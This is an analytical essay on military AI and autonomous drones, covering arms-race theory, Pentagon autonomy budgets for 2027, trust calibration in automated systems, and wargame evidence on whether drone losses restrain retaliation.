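Software makes this kind of deterrence harder. Work said in 2017 that Americans could guess what a new Russian tank could do by watching it cross Red Square, but would learn how good an adversary's AI was only in battle. If it turned out to be better than America's, he said, "that's going to be a bad day" (Breaking Defense, 2017). He meant this as a warning to Americans, but Russian and Chinese planners cannot see American software either, and they won't be deterred by an advantage they don't know about. The Pentagon could hold another demonstration, but this might help rivals copy the system or find a counter.

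Visible strength can also persuade a reckless government to attack sooner. In 1939 Hitler accepted that the arms race had turned against him, because his rivals had greater resources and had sped up their own programs. He decided to risk a European war anyway, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*

Some supporters of keeping pace add a moral argument. Work opposed a broadly worded ban on autonomous weapons because he thought it would also outlaw AI that would reduce friendly fire and civilian deaths by helping people aim more precisely, according to Breaking Defense (2019). Marks (2020) goes further and argues that developing lethal AI is a moral obligation.

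### What Ukraine, the United States and China have done

Ukraine's defence ministry set up a Defense AI Center in March 2026, with funding from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, told the Associated Press that AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival". Ukraine faces a larger and better-resourced enemy that is also automating. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters he was concerned about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities.

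Tsvok wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. If the war continues, he expects it to become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, with the advantage going to the side whose system has more data and interprets it better. Ukraine shares battlefield data with allied countries so they can train their software on it.

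Tsvok insists that he isn't aiming for "100% autonomy", and Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. But he told Reuters that AI systems could eventually work faster than people, and that keeping people involved would then slow decisions down. He asked "How do we keep up" with the decisions that his own side's autonomous systems propose, whereas Work had asked about the enemy's machines.

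On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, but Hegseth also wants this one to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally belong to the army, navy and air force. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a robot-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

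Hegseth took a lesson about organization from Ukraine. He said that no single type of drone wins wars, and that an army needs "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He gave the job of building it to a team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. On 30 November they set these deadlines in a memo:

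| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's legal powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if legislation doesn't come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

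They described a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". This is mostly the argument for fielding cheap weapons in large numbers. Despite the command's name, a remotely piloted drone would fit this mission as well as one that picks its own targets. In an October letter, the two men promised to measure success by how fast troops get a working solution to a problem, but added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

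China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which the side with the better AI is supposed to have the advantage. They see it as the successor to mechanized warfare, which depended on engines and armour, and to "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons. According to *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead* (Sablak, 2025), the army's official newspaper commented in 2025 that "winning through algorithms" would replace the traditional principle of "winning through tactics".

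Sablak, a US Army lieutenant, took the quotation from a news report about a Chinese military simulator. The simulator uses a model from the AI company DeepSeek to invent battle scenarios that test commanders' decisions. It could reportedly produce 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours, but this doesn't show that the scenarios were realistic. Sablak also mentions an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade", which the Chinese arms maker Norinco showed at an air show in 2024. The brigade combines armoured vehicles, drone swarms, loitering munitions and electronic warfare.

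A newspaper comment and an air-show display suggest that some people in China reason much as Work does, but they are weak evidence of how much authority Chinese commanders would give a machine in battle.

### When the rival reasons the same way

The main objection to this view is that one country's efforts to keep up give its rivals a reason to do the same. In a 2015 speech, US Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work justified American investment partly by pointing to Chinese spending on robotics and to a Russian general's prediction of a "fully roboticized unit" that could fight independently. He quoted American science advisers who had concluded that "we're already in this competition whether we like it or not". A Russian or Chinese planner could have quoted Work's speech in a budget request for the same purpose.

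This is a bigger problem for Work's aim of "overmatching capabilities" than for his aim of deterrence by denial. Two countries can each have the means to stop the other's attack, but only one can be superior. If both insist on superiority, both may pay for faster forces and end up less safe than before, which is the bad outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

Charles Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that whether a state should arm depends on whether a build-up is the best way to protect its security and other vital interests. A rival's response does not settle that question. If the state's situation requires a build-up, arming is its best option even though it might provoke a war. A build-up that the situation does not require is "suboptimal" and makes the state less safe and war more likely than necessary.

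He thinks a state that wants only security can be right to race under several conditions. One is when attacking is easier than defending, so a state that waits may be unable to recover from the first blow. It's unclear whether drones make attacking easier, since the cost of a raid can favour either side. Another is when the state is declining and faces a rising rival. Work thought America's margin of superiority was eroding, and by 2021 he considered its lead in AI much narrower than its traditional lead in military technology, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021).

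New technology can also justify a race if it makes obsolete the weapons that gave a state its advantage. Hegseth's comparison with the longbow implies that this is happening to the United States. If cheap drones can defeat expensive ships and tanks, the country with the most ships and tanks has the most to lose by failing to adapt.

The rival's motives also matter. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states, which want more than security, from insecure states, which arm because they are afraid. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but a build-up against an insecure one may increase the danger.

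A government that is unsure whether its rival is greedy or insecure has to weigh the risk of failing to deter it against the risk of provoking it. Suppose arming would cut the chance of war with a greedy rival from 30% to 10%, but raise the chance of war with an insecure one from 2% to 8%. Arming then makes war less likely only if the probability that the rival is greedy is above about 23%. If the new weapons are plainly defensive, so that they frighten an insecure rival less and raise the risk only to 4%, the threshold falls to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and no government knows the real ones, but they illustrate how a country could be right to build interceptors against a rival and still be wrong to build long-range attack swarms.

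Glaser's historical cases should worry anyone who uses his theory to justify a build-up. He examined the German navy and army before the First World War, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. The sample is small, but in nearly all of these cases he found that states had built up arms against their own security interests, according to Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for BMLV, Austria's defence ministry.

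Pankratz had doubts about drawing policy from these examples because they concern great powers of roughly equal standing, and he thought they didn't show how small and middle-sized states should behave. Ukraine is such a state, but its case is fairly easy because Russia has already invaded and Ukraine has little to gain by trying to reassure it. The United States and China are not at war, and each can still make the other more or less afraid by what it chooses to build.

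## The view that there is no arms race and that armies will be careful

Both views above assume that rival armies are racing, or soon will be. Sceptics doubt this, and also doubt that armies will hand important decisions to software they don't trust. The two main arguments for scepticism come from people who worry about other aspects of military AI. Paul Scharre, who fears a race in speed, denies that the competition is an arms race. Michael Horowitz, who has warned that autonomy speeds up war, thinks armies have strong reasons to be careful, especially with nuclear weapons. The arguments support each other, since an army can take its time if no rival is rushing ahead.

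### Wallace's test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre starts from the point that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Like electricity or the internal combustion engine, it has uses throughout the economy. He thinks the larger long-term advantages may come from civilian uses that make a country richer, because wealth eventually turns into military power. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, while Russia's grew by 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

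This history supports calling the competition a race rather than an arms race, but it is hardly reassuring, because the countries that industrialized late fared badly. An official who fears falling behind could cite the same figures.

Scharre's main argument is about military spending. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics, and the rivals need roughly comparable strength and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or give no exact number, but most look for unusually fast growth.

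Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the strength and policy conditions for an arms race, but not the spending condition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related military research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion.

However, 0.7% is a share of the budget, and Wallace's test concerns growth. If the $5 billion had doubled every year, it would have passed the test easily and still made up less than 3% of the same budget two years later. Scharre could fairly reply that Wallace was measuring total military spending, which such a small item could hardly affect. But there would then be two versions of the test, one for AI spending alone and one for the whole defence budget.

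### The American request for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and buys drones and the software that coordinates them. That was about 242 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

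Much of that increase comes from bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of drone programs, and that $53.6 billion of it was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. A better baseline is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The group would also have had up to five years to spend the money.

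| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| The group's request against its own budget the year before | +24,070% |
| $53.6 billion for autonomy against the $13.4 billion sought the year before | +300% |
| The same $53.6 billion spread evenly over five years, against $13.4 billion | −20% |

The first row compares most of American drone spending with the budget of one new office. The last row is too low, because officials planned to buy more in the early years and because "all unmanned efforts" did not include everything. Figures from the Congressional Research Service add up to a separate Pentagon request of about $5.8 billion for larger uncrewed aircraft. The middle row is probably the fairest, and it is far above Wallace's threshold.

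The request is still a poor measure of spending on AI, because it covers airframes, spare parts and supply lines as well as software, and people can steer many of the drones by remote control. The $5 billion in 2020 was for AI-related research alone, so the two figures don't show a tenfold rise in military AI.

It's also unclear how much of the growth comes from rivalry. The group took over Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific, which suggests that planners had China in mind. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney presented the new budget, he pointed to Ukraine's "drone-on-drone type warfare" and its low cost. Copying a friendly army's methods is different from responding to a rival's build-up, although the Pentagon presumably wants to use those methods against a rival.

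### What Congress did with the request

Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The White House wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. Breaking Defense called this a gamble, because the Republicans might lose a chamber of Congress in the November elections.

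The gamble has failed so far. In June two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated they did not think the Senate would pass the package (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). House Republicans proposed a smaller package in July, with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted its outline by two votes. The Senate did not vote on an outline before the elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Even the smaller bill would mostly have paid to replace munitions and cover other costs of the war with Iran, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026).

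In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Democrats then won control of Congress starting in January. President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before the handover, but *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans said it had no chance of passing without spending cuts to pay for it. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said reconciliation remained an option and he also wanted to explore working with Democrats.

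The ordinary spending bills contain much less for drones. House appropriators gave the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on 19 November that Senate appropriators had offered an additional $3 billion in a draft. If that is on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the group would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

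The Senate draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The Pentagon had sought $16.5 billion for autonomous and counter-drone systems the year before. The two figures may not cover the same categories, and the Pentagon may still have money left from a 2025 reconciliation law. Even so, American spending on autonomy could fall in a year when it was supposed to quadruple.

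The senators object to one-time payments for drones, though not to drones themselves, because they think such payments discourage companies from investing in factories. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they complain that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. This partly supports the view that armies adopt new technology slowly, since the Pentagon had both the money and the president's backing.

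Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technologist, had a different plan in case the bill failed. He said in June that the department could buy fewer "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning expensive traditional ones, to protect its low-cost autonomous weapons. The total budget would then not have to grow. Wallace's test, applied to the whole budget, could therefore miss an army that was automating as fast as it could.

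On that version of the test, the result for the United States depends on whether $350 billion from a single bill is counted. With that money, the request was 44% above the 2026 defence budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without it, Forecast International puts the increase at $91 billion, or about 9% before inflation, which is just under Wallace's threshold. Most of the $350 billion would have gone to things other than drones, including munitions, missile defence and critical minerals, so passing the test would have been evidence of a large military build-up but not of one driven by AI.

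### The other side of the race

By Wallace's definition, the United States and China are in an arms race over autonomy only if both countries' spending on it is growing abnormally at the same time. If American spending is not growing abnormally, there is no arms race, whatever China spends.

Neither China nor Russia publishes a figure for military AI, and their overall budgets are a poor substitute. China announced 7.2% increases in its official defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Many foreign analysts think the official figure omits a lot of spending. Russia's military spending has grown much faster since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the war would have raised it even without any competition over AI.

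Scharre's claim that "There is no AI arms race" was therefore easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. The American request would have passed Wallace's test for autonomy, but the money Congress will probably provide may not. Nobody can apply the test properly to the other side, which leaves a gap in the evidence both for and against an arms race.

### Richardson's equations

A year or two of fast growth would not show that two countries were in a spiral, even with perfect figures for both. A model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, explains why. It consists of two equations:

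dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here *x* is one country's annual spending and *y* is its rival's. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these amounts change. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending. The coefficients *m* and *n* measure fatigue, the drag from a country's own spending, which uses money people want for other things. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievance or ambition, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

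Suppose the second country permanently raises its spending by $1 billion. The first will raise its own by *a*/*m* billion dollars, the point at which fatigue cancels out the reaction. The second country then responds to each of those dollars with another *b*/*n* dollars, so a full round multiplies the original increase by *ab*/*mn*. Spending settles down if *mn* > *ab*, because each increase is then smaller than the one before, and grows without limit if *ab* > *mn*. The same reasoning, applied to shots instead of dollars, determined whether shooting between two automated forces would die out.

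For example, suppose both countries start by spending $1 billion a year, with *m* = *n* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 2. If *a* = *b* = 0.3, then *mn* is 0.25 and *ab* is 0.09, so the rivalry is stable. Both countries' spending settles at (*ng* + *ah*)/(*mn* − *ab*), or 1.6/0.16, which is $10 billion a year. If neither reacted to the other, both would settle at $4 billion. If *a* = *b* = 0.6, then *ab* is 0.36, which is more than *mn*, and their spending never settles.

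| Year | Each country's spending if *a* = *b* = 0.3 | Each country's spending if *a* = *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 5 | $6.7 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 10 | $8.8 billion | $37 billion |
| 20 | $9.8 billion | $135 billion |

In the first year, spending more than doubles in both cases, so both look like arms races by Wallace's standard. The difference only becomes obvious later, when spending grows about 9% between years 5 and 6 in the stable case and 25% in the other. Spending on any new weapon starts near zero, so Wallace's test will probably give false alarms for new technologies unless someone applies it over several years.

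One country that reacts weakly can be enough to prevent a spiral. If the first country has the strong reaction of 0.6 and the second the weak one of 0.3, *ab* is 0.18 and spending settles at about $31 billion for the first and $23 billion for the second, so a stable rivalry can still be very expensive.

The House Republicans who refused to add $350 billion to the national debt showed some of what Richardson called fatigue, but nobody has reliable values for any of the model's coefficients in military AI. The model also assumes that each country can see what the other spends, but much military software is secret, so governments may be reacting to rumours. Countries in the model respond mechanically, and Richardson himself said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

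### Why armies might stop to think

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that armies will be careful with AI because it is in their interest. He says many arguments that AI will cause a nuclear war assume that states will act against their own obvious interests. In his view, leaders like to keep control over escalation so that they can decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Above all, "militaries want their systems to work", and a system with serious safety flaws does not work well. He says the difficulty of fully validating AI is already one of the main obstacles to its adoption by the American military.

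One reply is that armed forces all over the world use computer networks they know hackers can get into. Horowitz answers that such a network works well unless somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm can also fail without being attacked, because its training data was poor or someone used it for the wrong job. This gives armies an extra reason to hesitate over AI, but the example of networks still suggests that they will accept a serious weakness if a system is useful enough.

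Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. Commanders regard such deaths as tragic, but also as a normal part of training and of developing new equipment. But Scharre also notes that the US Navy's submarine force has an extremely low accident rate because of its strict procedures, while the Soviet and Russian submarine force has a much higher one. So armed forces can be very careful when they decide that a failure would be intolerable, but their rivals may not be as careful.

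A weapon can also perform as a commander wants and still be dangerous. Altmann and Sauer's hypothetical swarms, which fired before they could be destroyed, might pass every test of how well they survive a battle. The tests would also have to cover the risk that the swarms start a battle, which is harder to measure and matters more to the president than to the officer buying the drones.

Armies may also be less careful in wartime, when Scharre thinks the temptation to skip testing would be particularly strong. Waiting six months for a more reliable drone is sensible in peacetime, but less so for an army that may lose a city in the meantime. Horowitz himself foresees disputes between soldiers who are reluctant to use unproven technology and governments that want it quickly because they expect war at machine speed. If governments usually win these disputes, soldiers' caution will not be enough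 to keep unproven weapons out of use.

Armies can also be too cautious about new weapons, even under the pressure of war. By the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technologies, but leading Union generals did not trust them and preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. Horowitz cites research finding that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance.

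### From overconfidence to calibrated trust

Horowitz expects trust in a military technology to pass through three stages, and the rifles illustrate the second. In the first stage, overconfidence, people think the technology is better than it is. Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which people think it is worse than it is, even as it keeps improving. Eventually, experience brings calibration, and people trust the technology about as much as it deserves.

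He calls the first stage the automation bias period. He cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which some people did a monitoring task alone and others had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, completely reliable indicators contradicted it.

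This is when Horowitz expects AI to be most dangerous to strategic stability. An overconfident military might rely on an algorithm to detect missile launches, or might take chances in a crisis because it believed its surveillance could find all the enemy's weapons. The risk in the second stage is that officers ignore software that could have helped them, such as a warning system that would have given leaders more time. Survey research from about a decade ago found that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities.

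Calibration is harder than it sounds, because the right amount of trust depends on the situation as well as on the machine. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million, and then about 99% of alarms would be false. If the chance rose to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, about 91% of alarms from the same system would be real. An officer who had learned over many quiet years to dismiss the alarms would be badly wrong in the crisis. One who simply remembered that the system was "99% reliable" would be badly wrong the rest of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

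Horowitz drew the three-stage curve to illustrate his idea and did not base it on measurements of any real weapon. He points out that some civilian technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. He also expects the stages to differ between people. He and Lauren Kahn found in a study that people who knew only a little about AI were the most likely to be overconfident in it, so he recommends training everyone from early-warning operators to senior policymakers.

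The stages may also be hard to get through if the technology keeps changing. Whitney told reporters that drones and the defences against them now evolve in weeks rather than years. An operator who has spent a year learning when to trust a program may receive a new version that fails in different ways, and could trust it too much or too little. Constant improvement might make accidents rarer, as Horowitz says, but it also gives people less time to learn what the remaining accidents look like.

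Horowitz thinks the speed of progress has a mixed effect. Fast progress could fix the flaws before they cause much trouble, and slow progress could lead armies not to use the software. He worries most about the case in between, where an algorithm is good enough to create enthusiasm but still has serious safety and reliability problems.

### Second strikes and Poseidon

In Horowitz's theory, states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack take more nuclear risks with AI because they have more to gain from it. Software that launches missiles faster also raises the risk of launching by mistake, and it offers little to a state with well-hidden submarines. It offers much more to a state that expects to lose its missiles and leaders in the first few minutes of a war. He therefore predicts that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted by automation than the United States.

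American behavior fits the theory so far. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. While developing the B-21 bomber, the Air Force chose to keep a crew on board. Robin Rand, the general in charge of the bomber force, said "I like the man in the loop", particularly because the plane would carry nuclear weapons.

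Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception to his claim that countries will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons for fear of losing control of them. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a massive nuclear weapon. It is closer to a torpedo than to a submarine, and in theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz notes disagreement over whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also talked about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

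He explains the exception by Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But that is different from doubting its second strike. Russia has a very large arsenal, including submarines and mobile missiles, and by most standards it could retaliate. If either kind of insecurity can explain an interest in automation, the theory will fit almost any country that automates. To test it fairly, analysts would need to rank states by confidence in their second strike before checking which ones took risks with AI.

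A weapon like Poseidon could give its owner less reason to strike first in a crisis, because an enemy would struggle to destroy a vehicle hidden in the ocean for years. The danger is that no one would be on board to notice a malfunction or question an order.

Dictators have another motive for automating, because many of them distrust their own officers. A loyal group at headquarters could run a force of robots with less risk of a mutiny or a coup. Horowitz thinks the same motive could apply to nuclear weapons, because an algorithm would not refuse an order to launch. A dictator's desire for systems that work would then be a reason to remove people, because they might disobey.

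AI could also change how confident a country is in its ability to launch a second strike. Horowitz doubts that better surveillance will make it easy to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, because an attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once, and they could move before its missiles arrived. He also shares the doubts about underwater drones that Johnson reported. But if the United States got much better at finding submarines, or China merely thought it had, China would have more reason to automate its nuclear forces, however careful the Americans were with theirs.

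## The view that fights between machines could restrain war

The most hopeful of the four views is that fights between machines could restrain war because drones carry no crew. A government that loses only machines has nobody to mourn, rescue or avenge, so it may find it easier to stop fighting. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident, as Lin-Greenberg notes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

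### Why a lost machine might matter less

Lin-Greenberg thinks governments retaliate partly out of calculation and partly out of anger. They want to prevent further attacks and avoid looking weak, but a small loss gives them less reason to retaliate for either purpose. Anger makes people want revenge and accept more risk to get it, but few people get very angry about losing a machine. A government can also keep quiet about losing a drone, since the enemy has no captured pilot to show on television.

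Drones could also let governments show resolve in smaller steps. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, quotes Lin-Greenberg as writing that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning the steps between peace and all-out war. A government defending an ally's waters could first send a drone to patrol them, and risk a crewed ship only if its rival ignored the drone.

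A cheap signal is less convincing, however. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a government would really fight. A government that would fight always sends a patrol. A bluffing government sends a crewed patrol one time in five, because it doesn't want to lose people over something it won't defend, but it sends a drone four times in five. On seeing a crewed patrol, the rival should raise its estimate that the government is serious from 50% to 83%. On seeing a drone, it should raise it only to 56%. (These numbers are invented.)

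Cheap automated defence might also restrain war by making attacks pointless. A country that can stop a raid over its own territory has less need to bomb the enemy's launch sites. Romania shot down three Russian drones in three days in July 2026. It then summoned the Russian ambassador and told him it was expelling a diplomat, according to *Romania Starts Shooting Down Stray Drones From Ukraine War* (Weeks, 2026). A pilot shot down at least one of the three, so this defence was neither cheap nor automated, but an army with good interceptor drones could do the same thing more often.

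Making attacks unprofitable is harder than making defence affordable. If a $50,000 drone would do $5 million of damage by getting through, launching it pays off on average unless the defender stops more than 99% of such drones. Drones that fail may still use up the defender's ammunition. On 1 March 2026, at the start of its campaign against the Gulf states, Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. It then moved to a steadier 190 to 392 strikes a day, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to sustain the pressure. Interceptors would have to be very effective as well as very cheap to make a government give up such a campaign.

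### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with American military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia.

In the scenario, Dakastan is an American ally in a border dispute with Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

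| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
| A military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

On the drone teams, one person jokingly asked where to bury the survivors, and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

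Seven teams is a small sample, but the result would be unlikely if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whichever aircraft they had, the chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

Because the crew of the MC-12 died, the games alone can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having people on board. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown, varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

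Three of the four drone teams still worried about looking weak, which was more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One planned to escort future drone flights with fighter jets and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. That plan would have put pilots back in danger and committed the United States to escalating over the next loss.

The games are too limited to support Cornell University Press's advertising claim that Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) proves "conclusively" that drones are much less destabilizing than commonly argued. Nobody played Katunia, so the games tested the first response to a shootdown but not the exchange that might follow. The players were American military personnel, but an elected politician would probably make the decision in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg also expects that a government could lose patience after repeated losses, especially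 if it has few drones to spare.

The players who showed restraint in these games had half an hour to talk. Nobody would have that time in a flash war, so the games do not show that people would hold back in one. The hopeful view is most plausible if machines do the fighting and people still decide whether to continue.

### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

The best-known real case began around 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a $130 million surveillance drone belonging to the US Navy. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace. The American commander said it had been flying at high altitude, about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast.

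President Donald Trump ordered strikes on three sites in Iran, then called them off. By his account, he asked how many people would die, a general told him 150, and he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due to start. He wrote that the strikes would not have been "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Conflict and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2020), the United States reportedly launched a cyberattack on equipment that Iran used to track commercial ships. The administration also added new sanctions.

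The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a broader war. Trump gave some support to this when he said that having nobody in the drone made "a big, big difference". But he had other reasons for restraint, many of which appear in a United States Institute of Peace (USIP) collection of statements. He thought someone "loose and stupid" might have fired the missile by mistake. His vice president, Mike Pence, said Trump doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorized it. Trump also said he wanted to get out of "these endless wars". All of these reasons favoured calling off the strikes, so we can't tell from this case which was decisive.

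The strikes also came very close to going ahead. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote in a memoir quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes* that cancelling them was the most irrational thing he had ever seen a president do. He recalled that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to persuade Trump to go ahead. None of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams recommended strikes, but Trump's real advisers wanted them, and he prevented them by changing his mind.

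Trump cancelled the strike because of the Iranians it would have killed. If the three sites had been automated radars with nobody nearby, he would have had less reason to cancel. As armies replace people with machines, they may feel less need to retaliate but also less reluctance to do so. The fighting could then stay among machines, as optimists expect, or it could go on for longer.

A case from six months later fits Lin-Greenberg's theory better. On 27 December 2019, an Iranian-backed militia fired rockets at a base in Iraq and killed an American contractor. Two days later, according to USIP, American airstrikes on the militia reportedly killed at least 25 people. The president, who had been unwilling to kill 150 people over a drone, was prepared to kill dozens after an American died. However, the targets were different, and bombing a militia carries less risk of a large war than bombing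 Iran.

### Two American losses in 2026

A more recent case goes against the theory. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a shaky ceasefire took effect in April. At the end of May, American aircraft struck Iranian radar and drone-control sites in response to actions that included the shootdown of an MQ-1 drone, according to *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) by CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the Middle East. The drone was from the same family as the Predator in the wargames. One of the sites struck was at Goruk. In 2019, a general said the missile that hit the Global Hawk came from near there, according to Overt Defense's *Iran Shoots Down US Navy RQ-4N Global Hawk* (2019).

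About a week later an American Apache helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz. An uncrewed boat rescued both pilots, who were unhurt. The United States responded by striking air defences, ground control stations and surveillance radars near the strait, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran's Attack on Apache* (2026). It had struck much the same kinds of targets after the loss of the drone.

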